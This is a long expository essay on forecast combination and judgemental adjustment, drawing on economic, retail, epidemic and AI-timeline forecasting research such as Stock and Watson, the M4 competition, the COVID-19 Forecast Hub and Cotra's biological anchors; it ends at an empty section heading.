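Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. They put each predictor, such as an interest rate or the money supply, into its own small regression alongside past output growth. They then combined the resulting forecasts in various ways and compared the combinations with an autoregression, which forecasts growth from its own past values. An autoregression is close to trend extrapolation because it doesn't model causes.

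The individual forecasts did worse than the autoregression on average, and their accuracy varied by country and period. The combinations often did better. *An approach to increasing forecast-combination accuracy through VAR error modeling* (Weigt and Wilfling, 2018) reprints results for 39 cases, covering seven countries, two measures of output (real GDP and industrial production) and horizons of two, four and eight quarters. French GDP is missing because the series was too short. The error measure is the mean squared error divided by the autoregression's, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

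The simple average scored below 1 in 25 cases, above 1 in 11, and 1.00 in the other three. Its best result was 0.86, for US industrial production four quarters ahead, and its worst was 1.16, for French industrial production at the same horizon. The table averages the results over countries and output measures. It includes two combinations whose weights change in response to past errors, one slowly and one quickly.

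| Horizon | Simple average | Slowly drifting weights | Quickly drifting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 quarters | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 quarters | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 8 quarters | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.22 |

The simple average had a small advantage, which disappeared in forecasts two years ahead. Slowly drifting weights did better on average, but much less consistently. At eight quarters they cut the relative error to 0.32 for Italian GDP and raised it to 1.53 for British GDP. Quickly drifting weights did badly at that horizon, probably because the latest error available to learn from came from a forecast made two years earlier.

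Stock and Watson found that the most successful combinations were the least sensitive to recent performance. They thought this was hard to explain if the economy is stable. The 39 cases also amount to fewer than 39 independent tests, because the seven economies share many booms and recessions.

Weigt and Wilfling also tried forecasting output with one larger model, a vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts several variables together from the past values of all of them. The smallest version used output, consumer prices and, for most countries, an interest rate, while the largest added series such as share prices, oil, gold and employment. Averaged over the 39 cases, the small VARs had errors about 32% larger than the simple average's. The large VARs' errors were 62% larger with fixed coefficients and 216% larger with coefficients that changed over time. The simple average never beat the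 plain autoregression by more than 14%, so all of the VARs also did worse than the plain autoregression.

The theory of estimation error predicts this result. A VAR with twelve variables and four past values of each has 49 coefficients in every equation, and the test began with fewer than 90 quarters of data. But the comparison isn't quite fair to single models. The VARs used fewer series than the combinations did, and Weigt and Wilfling had little reason to tune them because they included them as a reference point.

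Their own method adjusted the forecasts before combining them. It used the past errors of all the forecasts to predict each forecast's next error, added that prediction to the forecast, and averaged the corrected forecasts. With settings fixed in advance and coefficients that could change over time, this cut the simple average's error by 5.1%, but with constant coefficients it raised the error by 3.9%. The reduction reached about 18% only when they chose the best settings for each case after seeing the outcomes, and they treat that figure as an upper limit.

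In *Forecasting Employment Growth in Missouri with Many Potentially Relevant Predictors*, Rapach and Strauss (2005) applied Stock and Watson's approach to one US state. They made forecasts from 22 predictors at horizons of 3 to 24 months, combined them in 20 ways, and tested the results on 1995 to 2005. The simple average beat an autoregression at every horizon. Shrinkage did better still at the two longest horizons, with mean squared errors up to 29% below the autoregression's at one year and up to 49% below at two years.

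Their shrinkage formula gives each forecast the weight

λ × estimated weight + (1 − λ) / n,

where n is the number of forecasts and λ depends on the length of the record. With T past outcomes and the stronger of their two settings,

λ = 1 − n / (T − n),

or zero if that is negative. With 22 forecasts and 44 past outcomes, λ is zero and the weights are equal. With 100 past outcomes it is 0.72, so the estimated weights count for most of the total. Some of the other combining methods failed to beat the autoregression at all. The gain at two years is striking, but it comes from one series over a decade with one recession.

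### M4 and M5

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised competitions on a much larger scale. In the first M competition, reported in 1982, entrants forecast 1,001 series. Wang and colleagues note that a simple average beat the individual methods. The fourth competition, M4, ran from January to May 2018 and used 100,000 real series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. Entrants forecast up to six years ahead for yearly series, 18 months for monthly series and 48 hours for hourly series.

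One of the main error measures was the symmetric percentage error, which divides the absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 110 for an outcome of 100 has an error of 10/105, or 9.5%. The organisers' benchmark was itself a combination of forecasts, the simple average of three versions of exponential smoothing. Exponential smoothing estimates the current level of a series by giving recent values more weight than old ones.

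The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of mostly statistical methods. Simple combinations also did well, according to Wang and colleagues: an equally weighted one came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall. None of the pure machine-learning entries beat the benchmark.

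The winner was a hybrid by Slawek Smyl, then a data scientist at Uber, with an error 9.4% below the benchmark's. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, explains how it worked. For a quarterly or monthly series, exponential smoothing updates the level l and the seasonal factor s after each new value y:

new level = α × y / s + (1 − α) × old level,
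next year's s = β × y / l + (1 − β) × this year's s.

Smyl divided recent values by the level and the seasonal factors, took logarithms, and fed the results to a neural network. He removed the straight-line trend from the smoothing equations, so the network had to supply the trend. The forecast was

exp(network output) × level × seasonal factor.

If the level is 200, the seasonal factor for the coming quarter is 1.1 and the network's output is 0.05, the forecast is 1.051 × 200 × 1.1, or about 231.

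The same training procedure set the parameters of both parts. Each series had its own smoothing parameters, but many series shared the network's weights, so a short series could benefit from patterns in longer ones. Early versions forecast too high, which Smyl corrected inside the model by penalizing forecasts above the outcome slightly more than forecasts below it during training.

The runner-up, from a team at the University of A Coruña and Monash University that included Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, kept a set of standard methods separate and combined their forecasts. The team held back the end of each series and measured how well each method forecast it. They also calculated features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. A machine-learning algorithm then learned how these features related to each method's errors, and used them to weight the methods for each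 series. The combined forecasts' error was about 6.6% below the benchmark's.

This avoids much of the estimation error behind the forecast combination puzzle because the team could estimate the relation between features and weights from 100,000 series.

Smyl's entry beat the other by about three percentage points, but both were combinations, so the result was not a win for a single model over a combination. Smyl trained the whole system several times, sometimes on different subsets of the series, and averaged the forecasts from these runs and from the last stages of training. His result doesn't show how much of the margin came from joining the two methods and how much from averaging. The two entries also differed in many other ways, including the neural network's design.

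The M4 competition provides little evidence about structured models because entrants could only extrapolate. The series came without dates or explanatory variables, and the only other information was a broad category such as finance.

Entrants in the M5 competition, held in 2020, forecast the daily sales of Walmart products 28 days ahead, using prices and a calendar of events as well as past sales. The 42,840 series included totals for product groups, stores and states. The competition measured squared error, scaled to each series' past variability and weighted by the value of its sales. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, report that the winner's error was 22.4% below that of the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. Only about 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark.

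The winner trained many models of one machine-learning type on different groups of products and stores, and forecast each product's sales with an equally weighted average of six of them. The runner-up also averaged models of this type, but used multipliers to bring their totals closer to a neural network's forecasts for whole stores and states. This resembles a planner correcting a detailed model against the overall trend. The runner-up's forecasts were 21.3% better than the benchmark and almost as accurate as the winner's, but one entry isn't enough to tell how well such corrections work in general.

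### Economic theory and statistical models

Central banks face a problem closer to the transport ministry's, because they have both models built from stated causes and purely statistical ones. Their main structured model, the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, derives the path of the economy from assumptions about what households, firms and the central bank want and what limits them. A VAR makes no such assumptions, but has many coefficients to estimate from a short history.

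Del Negro and Schorfheide (2003), in *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs*, combined the two approaches in one model. They used a simple DSGE model to set the prior for a VAR, meaning the beliefs about its coefficients before seeing the data. In effect, their method generates λT artificial observations from the DSGE model, adds them to the T real ones, and estimates the VAR on both.

When λ is zero, the result is an ordinary VAR. As λ grows, the coefficients approach the values that the economic theory implies. Suppose a single coefficient is 0.9 in the real data and 0.6 in the artificial data, and each observation is equally informative. With 100 real quarters and λ = 0.5, there are 50 artificial quarters, and the estimate is

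(100 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.6) / 150 = 0.8.

This method adjusts a statistical model internally, towards a structured one. It averages the models' coefficients instead of their forecasts, so the merged model still describes how the variables affect each other. Del Negro and Schorfheide could therefore use it to analyse policy as well as to forecast. The data can also help choose λ, since a value that makes the observed history more probable deserves more trust.

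Del Negro and Schorfheide found the forecasts competitive with standard benchmarks, which is a modest result. One such benchmark, the Minnesota prior, contains no economic theory and pulls each variable's forecast towards its latest value. If a prior from theory does about as well, much of the benefit may come from steadying the coefficients, whether or not the values they are pulled towards come from theory. In tests on a wide range of macroeconomic series, the two approaches that improved accuracy most consistently were a Minnesota prior on a larger model and a plain average of that model's forecast with a smaller model's.

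Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016), in *Dynamic prediction pools*, combined forecasts from two separate DSGE models of the US economy. One included financial frictions, the obstacles that make borrowing more expensive when lenders are worried, and used the gap between corporate and government bond yields as data. The other had neither. The forecasts covered output growth and inflation, averaged over four quarters, from 1992 to 2011.

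Their method is a linear pool with a weight that changes over time. A particle filter keeps many candidate values of the weight and assigns more probability to those that gave the outcome a higher density. Suppose the only candidates for the financial model's weight are 0.2 and 0.8, and they are equally likely at first. The financial model then gives the outcome a density of 0.30 and the other model 0.05. The pool's density is 0.10 with the first candidate and 0.25 with the second, so the second candidate's probability rises from 50% to 71%, and the average weight on the financial model rises from 0.50 to 0.63.

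Bayesian model averaging would raise it to 0.86 and would eventually give one model nearly all the weight, as it did with the coin. In the dynamic pool, the weight can drift between outcomes, so old evidence gradually counts for less and a model that has forecast badly can regain weight.

*Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, tests the two models on the 2008 financial crisis. It compares the forecasts they would have made on 10 January 2009, when official output data ran only to the third quarter of 2008. The model without frictions missed the collapse in output almost completely. The model with frictions forecast fourth-quarter output about as well as a panel of professional forecasters. It also predicted a very slow recovery with low inflation, which is roughly what happened.

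Yet for long calm stretches between 1991 and 2011, the model without financial frictions forecast better. The pool's weight was spread widely when the models did about equally well, and moved strongly towards the model with financial frictions during the crisis. This shift came early enough to keep the pool's accuracy close to the better model's during the recession. Del Negro and colleagues calculated the weights using only data available at the time.

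They chose the two models afterwards, though. The post explains that before the crisis, many macroeconomists thought yield gaps and other financial variables helped little with forecasting. A central bank in 2007 might therefore not have had the financial model in its pool, and a weighting scheme can only shift weight between models in the pool. A reader commented on the post that the simpler model was usually only slightly better, while the financial model was sometimes much better. The reader would also put little faith in a prediction of the next swing in the weights, because there had been so few swings.

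### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, run by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, began collecting weekly forecasts of the epidemic from dozens of teams. Some teams used mechanistic models, which simulate people moving between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. Others fitted statistical models to recent counts. The Hub combined the forecasts into an ensemble.

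Each team submitted a set of quantiles for every state and each of the next four weeks. The Hub at first averaged the teams' values at each quantile. In July 2020 it switched to the median, so that one extreme forecast could not move the ensemble far.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021, comparing the ensemble with 27 models that had submitted regularly. They used the weighted interval score, which approximates the continuous ranked probability score. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate, ranking in the top half for more than 85% of the outcomes it forecast. No single model did so, although some more often had the best forecast. About a third of the models were no more accurate than a naive baseline of no change from the latest week.

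The Hub's researchers also tested whether weights based on past accuracy would help. Ray and colleagues found the unweighted median a good choice, because teams' relative accuracy kept changing and some submissions didn't match the reported data. This agrees with Stock and Watson's result for output growth. Trained weights could help when a few teams consistently did well.

The ensemble was much less reliable for cases, especially when the epidemic changed direction. Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams, made between August 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead. Ensembles again did better than other approaches, but as cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the forecasts' 95% intervals contained the outcome less than half the time. Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow cases by several weeks,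 so forecasters can often anticipate a rise.

A median can make turning points harder to predict. If nine teams expect cases to keep rising and three expect them to start falling, the median will lie among the nine, however good the three teams' reasons are. A linear pool would keep the three teams' forecasts as a second peak in the distribution, with a quarter of the probability. Neither method helps if almost every team overlooks the same cause, such as a new variant or a change in how often people meet. The ensemble's record also doesn't show how much a mechanistic model gains from being averaged with a statistical one, because the ensemble mixed so many models of both kinds.

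### Applying the results to one-off forecasts

A transport ministry forecasting ten years ahead, or a researcher forecasting when AI will reach a milestone, lacks most of the data and feedback that made these methods work. The M4 runner-up learned its weights from 100,000 series. The Forecast Hub could score a one-week forecast a week later, and even the slowest of the economic tests gave feedback within two years. A one-off forecast has a single outcome, which arrives too late to change the weights.

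The targets in these tests also kept much the same definition throughout. Statistical agencies revise GDP and states correct their death counts, but forecasters broadly agreed on what they were predicting. By contrast, forecasters may still disagree about whether an AI milestone has been reached.

Forecasters can still use a simple average or a median without a record of past accuracy. But the evidence for simple averages comes mostly from short horizons, and in Stock and Watson's data their advantage over an autoregression disappeared by the two-year horizon.

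## Experiments on correcting a model's forecast by judgement

In most of those tests, every forecast came from a model. When one comes from a person and past results are available, a forecaster can average it with a statistical forecast, or can estimate the person's usual bias and remove it. Goodwin (2000) compared these two methods in *Correct or combine?*. Companies more often let a person adjust a statistical forecast, and researchers have checked many thousands of these adjustments against actual sales.

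### Correcting a biased forecaster

Goodwin corrected judgements with a method that the economist Henri Theil published in 1966. It splits the mean squared error into three parts:

(mA − mF)² + (sF − r·sA)² + (1 − r²)·sA².

Here mA and mF are the average outcome and the average forecast, sA and sF are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The first part is large if the forecasts are too high or too low on average, and the second is large if they vary too much or too little. No linear correction can remove the third part.

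Suppose a ministry official forecasts electric cars' share of sales in many regions. The forecasts average 22% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the outcomes average 20% with a standard deviation of 4, and r is 0.8. The mean squared error is 4 + 3.24 + 5.76 = 13. The ministry then fits a regression of past outcomes on past forecasts:

outcome = b0 + b1 × forecast.

The slope b1 is r·sA/sF = 0.64, and the intercept b0 is 20 − 0.64 × 22, or about 5.9. A new forecast of 30% becomes 5.9 + 0.64 × 30, or about 25%. This correction removes the first two parts of the error and leaves 5.76. If the ministry estimated the coefficients from only ten past forecasts, the expected error would be about 7.2.

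In Goodwin's experiments, students forecast sales series in which promotions sometimes disturbed the usual pattern. Correcting the students' forecasts made them more accurate. Averaging the students' forecasts with those from statistical software also improved on the students' own, but the average beat the software only in periods with special events, about which the students had extra information. With real sales forecasts, averaging beat both the managers and the statistical method at both companies where he tried it. Correction beat the managers at two of three companies, and the improvement was statistically significant at only one.

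Correcting a person's forecast makes better use of what the person already said but, unlike averaging, can't add information the person lacked. *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression*, which describes an experiment with 100 people, warns that Theil's method can make forecasts worse by correcting for a bias that no longer exists. Giving recent forecasts more weight in the regression helped in some conditions.

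### Half model, half manager

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, tested an equal-weight average of a model's and a manager's forecasts at five companies. Two were forecasting catalogue sales of fashion goods, and three were forecasting how many customers would redeem coupons. The average beat both the model and the manager in all five cases. Its R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, was on average 0.09, or 16%, higher than that of the better of the two.

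The managers' forecasts in this test were independent of the model's. If a manager sees the model's forecast first and then changes it, averaging the two versions halves the change. Halving it may help, but only if the manager tends to change the forecast too much.

### Adjustments at four companies

Most companies let managers see the model's forecast before they make their own judgement. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products at four companies (*Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, 2006; published in 2009 as *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*). Three manufacturers, of medicines, food and household products, forecast a month ahead, and a retailer forecast a week ahead. At each company, software extrapolated past sales, and then staff from departments such as sales, marketing and production met to agree a final forecast. The manufacturers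 changed between 61% and 92% of the software's forecasts, while the retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another.

The table gives the percentage error before and after adjustment, for the forecasts that people changed.

| Direction | Manufacturers, mean error | Manufacturers, median error | Retailer, mean error | Retailer, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 29% → 40% | 20% → 18% | 32% → 65% | 21% → 43% |
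| Downward | 47% → 27% | 21% → 16% | 41% → 29% | 25% → 21% |

Downward adjustments improved accuracy on every measure. The manufacturers' upward adjustments improved the typical forecast but raised the mean error, because a few made the forecast much worse. The error measure exaggerates this somewhat because it divides by actual sales, which limits the error to 100% when a forecast is too low but not when it is too high.

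The retailer's results are not a fair test of judgement. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, explain that its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. The staff might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 for this reason and still call it a forecast.

Overall, adjustments reduced the manufacturers' mean error by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had banned upward adjustments, the gain would have been about 9 points, averaged over all the forecasts that staff changed. Fildes and Goodwin put it at over 20 points, but that is the average gain on the downward adjustments alone.

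Large adjustments were more reliable than small ones. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 74% of the larger half moved the forecast in the right direction, against 55% of the smaller half. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people need good information before they will risk a large change, while many small changes are just tinkering.

Fildes and colleagues then tested some remedies on later data they had held back. Halving every adjustment reduced the median error on upward adjustments from 22% to 18% for the manufacturers and from 42% to 31% for the retailer. On downward adjustments, it raised the retailer's median error from 19% to 23%. The manufacturers' fell slightly, but only because of one company. The paper also reports that halving raised the manufacturers' mean error on downward adjustments from 29.8% to 49.3%, which can't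 be right if all the means cover the same forecasts. Halving an adjustment gives the average of the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts. The unadjusted forecasts had a mean error of 52.6%, so the mean error after halving could not have exceeded 41.2%.

For the retailer, a regression that estimated how much weight to give each company's adjustments was much more accurate than halving them, with median errors of 21% for upward adjustments and 12% for downward ones. Cancelling the smaller half of the adjustments improved accuracy little, so the main reason to stop making small adjustments is to save time.

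### Evidence from other forecasts

Later studies of company forecasts also found mixed results. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically reduced bias and error for just over half of the products, and the results varied a lot between datasets. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reviews several other studies. In one from 2013, managers' adjustments for promotions at a manufacturer were often too large. In another from 2019, adjustments became larger and more positive as the sale date approached, but not consistently more accurate.

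In nearly all of this work, people adjusted a trend extrapolation that did not include causes such as promotions, so anyone who knew about one could add information. They would have less to add to a structured model. The closest evidence on adjusting structured models comes from economics. *Man vs. Model?* (McNees, 1990) compared forecasters' adjusted forecasts with the same economic models' mechanical forecasts. Adjustment improved accuracy more often than not, with some significant exceptions.

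### Why adjustments help or hurt

Adjustments help most when the forecaster has information that isn't in the model. At the four companies this information was usually about a promotion, though staff also adjusted for price changes, the weather and stock levels.

Optimism is the most likely reason upward adjustments did worse. About a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, and another third were in the right direction but too large. When staff followed a wrong adjustment with an upward one, the second was wrong 43% of the time. Fildes and colleagues considered whether staff had only expected a promotion to work too soon, but the second adjustment should then usually have been right.

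People also see patterns in random variation and find explanations for them. Fildes and Goodwin retell a story from December 2003, when US government bonds rose after the capture of Saddam Hussein and fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News attributed both movements to the capture. In a 1995 laboratory study, people kept making harmful adjustments even when a display showed the adjustments were costing them money. Fildes and Goodwin suggest an illusion of control, in which the effort of adjusting a forecast makes people feel they can predict random movements in sales.

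Anchoring means starting from a number and moving too little away from it. Nearly half of the manufacturers' downward adjustments were in the right direction but too small, which would explain why halving them did little good. Forecasters can also anchor on numbers other than the model's forecast. In an experiment, Fahimnia and colleagues told 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, the company's target for avoiding empty shelves. During promotions, people given a high target tended to forecast too much demand, even though the target should affect how much stock to order, not how much customers will want to buy.

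A forecaster may also adjust for something that the model already includes. Suppose the ministry's structured model forecasts a share of 30% next year, made up of 26% plus 4 points for an announced fall in battery prices. An official reads the announcement, correctly estimates its effect at 4 points, and raises the forecast to 34%. The forecast then includes 8 points for a 4-point effect. If the model had left out the price fall, it would have forecast 26%, and the same adjustment would have correctly raised the forecast to 30%.

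It is better to check whether the model's inputs include the price fall, but an official who can't find out could add 2 points instead of 4. The forecast will then be wrong by 2 points either way, for a squared error of 4. Adding all 4 points gives a squared error of 16 if the model already includes the fall and zero if it doesn't, and adding nothing gives the reverse. The half adjustment therefore has a lower expected squared error than either alternative if the chance that the model includes the fall is between 25% and 75%.

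Results differ on how often people make this mistake. According to Fahimnia and colleagues, people in a 2023 study whose models already covered promotions often misread the information and adjusted too much. But in a 2020 study, giving people forecasts that fully included promotions almost eliminated their bias and cut their random error by 20%.

### Language models as adjusters

Researchers have recently used language models to adjust forecasts. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, describe a system built at the travel company Trip.com. A statistical model makes a baseline forecast, which the language model can't overwrite. The language model looks up holidays and past sales, then edits a separate copy of the forecast through a few permitted operations, such as multiplying it over a range of dates. The system logs each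 change and the evidence for it.

One experiment used daily ticket sales for a single Chinese air route around the Spring Festival of February 2026. The baseline model forecast that sales would stay at their pre-holiday level, and its mean percentage error for the holiday period was 263%. A second statistical model, which included holiday information, had an error of 156%. The language model made two changes based on the same lunar calendar days in earlier years, and its error was 33%. This is a large gain from adding information that the baseline was known to lack, but it comes from one holiday on one route.

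*JudgeCast* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a language model sees past cases with the same pattern of judgements, then decides the size of each correction and records a reason. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which is closer to Blattberg and Hoch's test, reports that combining a language-model system's forecasts with the market consensus was more accurate than using the consensus alone.

### Working rules

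Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, advises people to adjust when they know something that the statistical forecast doesn't include. Armstrong et al. (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, advise against unstructured adjustments. The evidence for this advice comes mostly from promotions and holidays, but the reasoning applies to any forecast. The size of the adjustment is harder to estimate for a one-off event, because the forecaster has no equivalent of the earlier Spring Festivals that Trip.com's system could look up. Harvey suggests breaking the adjustment into parts and asking more than one person to estimate it.

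Harvey also recommends keeping records of how past adjustments turned out, and Fildes and colleagues recommend recording the reason for each one. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded reasons, but none of the four companies did so effectively. Three had software with space for notes, but staff couldn't use their notes to explain past adjustments. The four companies' data therefore can't show how much good records would have helped. For a one-off forecast, a written reason still lets colleagues check for double counting, but there will be no series of outcomes to learn from.

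The evidence for averaging the adjusted forecast with the unadjusted one comes much more from repeated business forecasts. Averaging helped with upward adjustments because staff were too optimistic about next month's sales, but it made forecasts less accurate where staff had adjusted too little. Nobody has a comparable record for adjustments to long-range forecasts, such as those that Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo make to their models of AI progress. Without such a record, averaging the two forecasts equally, which halves the adjustment, is a reasonable hedge when the forecaster can't tell whether the model already includes the reason for the adjustment.

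Statistical correction, whether by Theil's method or by weights for upward and downward adjustments, needs the most data. Fildes and colleagues estimated their weights from several thousand past adjustments. The weights did little to improve the manufacturers' downward adjustments, which were already about the right size on average.

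## Compute-based AI forecasts built as weighted mixtures

Researchers who made forecasts of advanced AI between 2020 and 2023 had no past outcomes to estimate weights or corrections from, so they chose both by judgement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the best known of these forecasts, treats the forecast's central date of about 2050 as roughly twenty years too late. But the forecasters published their weights and assumptions, so others can still check how each choice affected the date.

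### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked when a developer could first afford the computation needed to train it. Epoch AI summarized her method in 2022.

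Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She measured this in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made several guesses at the computation behind it. Each guess is an anchor, which she used to estimate how much computation the training would require.

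The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each computed as much as a nematode worm. Three neural-network anchors assume a network with the brain's processing power. They differ in effective horizon length, Cotra's term for how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. The genome anchor assumes the same processing power, but only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

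| Anchor | Median requirement in FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network with a short, medium or long horizon | 10^32, 3 × 10^34 or 10^37 | 65% in total |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All of the anchors are far too low | – | 10% |

The weights are subjective. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because it implied a substantial chance that AI systems with no more compute than AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, would already be transformative.

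To turn a requirement into a date, she extrapolated three trends that multiply together:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms.

She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold fall. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. If that also takes 2.5 years, effective compute doubles

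1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 = 1.3

times a year. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so each extra zero in the requirement delays the date by about 2.6 years. The delay rises to about four years once spending reaches its cap. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest uncertainty. It ranges from one second to a billion, which makes a difference of more than 20 years.

Her model gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

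### A mixture over one input

Cotra's calculation is a linear pool, but only over the compute requirement. If Ri is the requirement under anchor i, wi is its weight and C(t) is the effective compute that a developer can afford by year t, then

P(arrival by t) = Σ wi × P(Ri ≤ C(t)).

In a year when a developer can afford 10^35 FLOP, the lifetime anchor contributes nearly all of its 5 percentage points and the evolution anchor contributes little. The mixture accounts only for uncertainty about the compute requirement. Every anchor uses the same C(t), so an error in the spending, price or algorithm trend moves all the anchors' dates in the same direction.

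Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months. Cotra used her judgement to assume a slower rate, because researchers can improve results on a narrow, well-defined test more easily than on a transformative task. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model. With the 16-month rate, each tenfold increase in the computation required would have added about 2.0 years to the forecast instead of 2.6, so all the anchors would have given earlier dates.

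A linear pool suits the anchors because they are rival hypotheses. For example, training can't require both a short horizon and a long one. A logarithmic pool of the short-horizon and evolution anchors, with equal weights and widths, would centre on about 3 × 10^36 FLOP, a value that is unlikely under either anchor.

One reader of *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of her report, objected to averaging her model with anything else. The reader compared it to a climate model and thought it was a mistake to average its date with one from the trend in world output. Instead, the reader thought forecasters should derive their dates from variations on Cotra's model. For example, someone who thought data was the main obstacle could raise the requirement and add a trend for data collection.

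This is a direct argument for adjusting within one model. It works well for doubts that a forecaster can express as a different requirement or growth rate, but less well for doubts about whether compute determines the date at all. Forecasters who all start from one model will also share its mistakes.

In 2022, Cotra adjusted her own forecast by lowering the level of capability she would count as transformative and raising the probability that scaling up current methods would be enough. Epoch AI gives her new median as 2040.

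### Base rates and research effort

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive if all they had heard since 1956 was how much effort went into AI research each year and that it had not yet produced AGI. He left out the question of how AI works. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost.

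Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year from 1956 to 2020 was one failed trial, the chance for the next year is 1/66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20%. But the rule also implies that AI research had a 50% chance of success in its first year, which he considered far too high.

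He replaced that 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/X, chosen by comparison with other ambitious technologies that a serious research field was trying to build. In his preferred version, the chance after n failures is

1/(X + n).

With X = 300, this is 1/364 for the next year and about 4% by 2036. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years raises the 2036 figure to 8%, and counting growth in compute raises it to 15%, because Davidson expected both to grow quickly, which would mean many more trials.

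Davidson then combined these versions using a form of Bayesian model averaging. In his central case, he put 30% on each of the three ways of counting trials and 10% on AGI being impossible, then revised these weights according to how well each had predicted the failures so far. The resulting probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, close to the plain weighted average of the three figures, and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. The first-trial probability mattered most, and it depended on a highly subjective choice of comparable technologies.

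### Adding feedback to the model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement but let AI take over tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. In his model, better AI makes effective compute grow faster, which produces better AI, whereas Cotra's trends don't speed up as AI improves.

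His main question was how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this needed 10,000 times more effective compute, or four tenfold increases. If effective compute grew tenfold every two years, this would take eight years. If growth instead sped up by 50% after each tenfold increase, the four increases would take 2, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 years, or 4.8 in total.

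In Davidson's more detailed full model, the transition took about 12 years with human investment alone and about 5 with AI doing part of the research. A Monte Carlo simulation over the uncertain inputs gave a median of about 3 years and an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. He then adjusted this output by eye, because the model left out sudden jumps in progress and delays in training and deploying AI. The median stayed at 3 years, while the interval widened to 0.3 to 20 years.

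The model also moved the median date for AGI to 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 that Davidson gives for Cotra's model. The feedback was partly responsible, but Davidson also allowed more spending on the largest training run and considered that developers might automate tasks sooner by using far more compute to run their AI. A mixture over compute requirements could not have shown any of these effects, because they change how fast effective compute grows.

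*GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, extends the feedback to investment across the whole economy. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which automates tasks and raises output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research. An optional component represents investors who are unsure how much compute automation requires and revise their beliefs as they see results. Cautious investors spend less, so uncertainty affects the course of events in the model as well as the width of the forecast.

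With its default settings, GATE projects that about 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, would go to AI immediately. Epoch AI called this unrealistic and advised against treating the results as precise predictions. Its 2025 impact report listed calibration against real-world data as further work. A modeller could use the spending trend inside the model by raising the costs of rapid expansion until GATE reproduced recent spending, much as the ministry's analyst weakened the response to battery prices.

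### Epoch AI's weighted review

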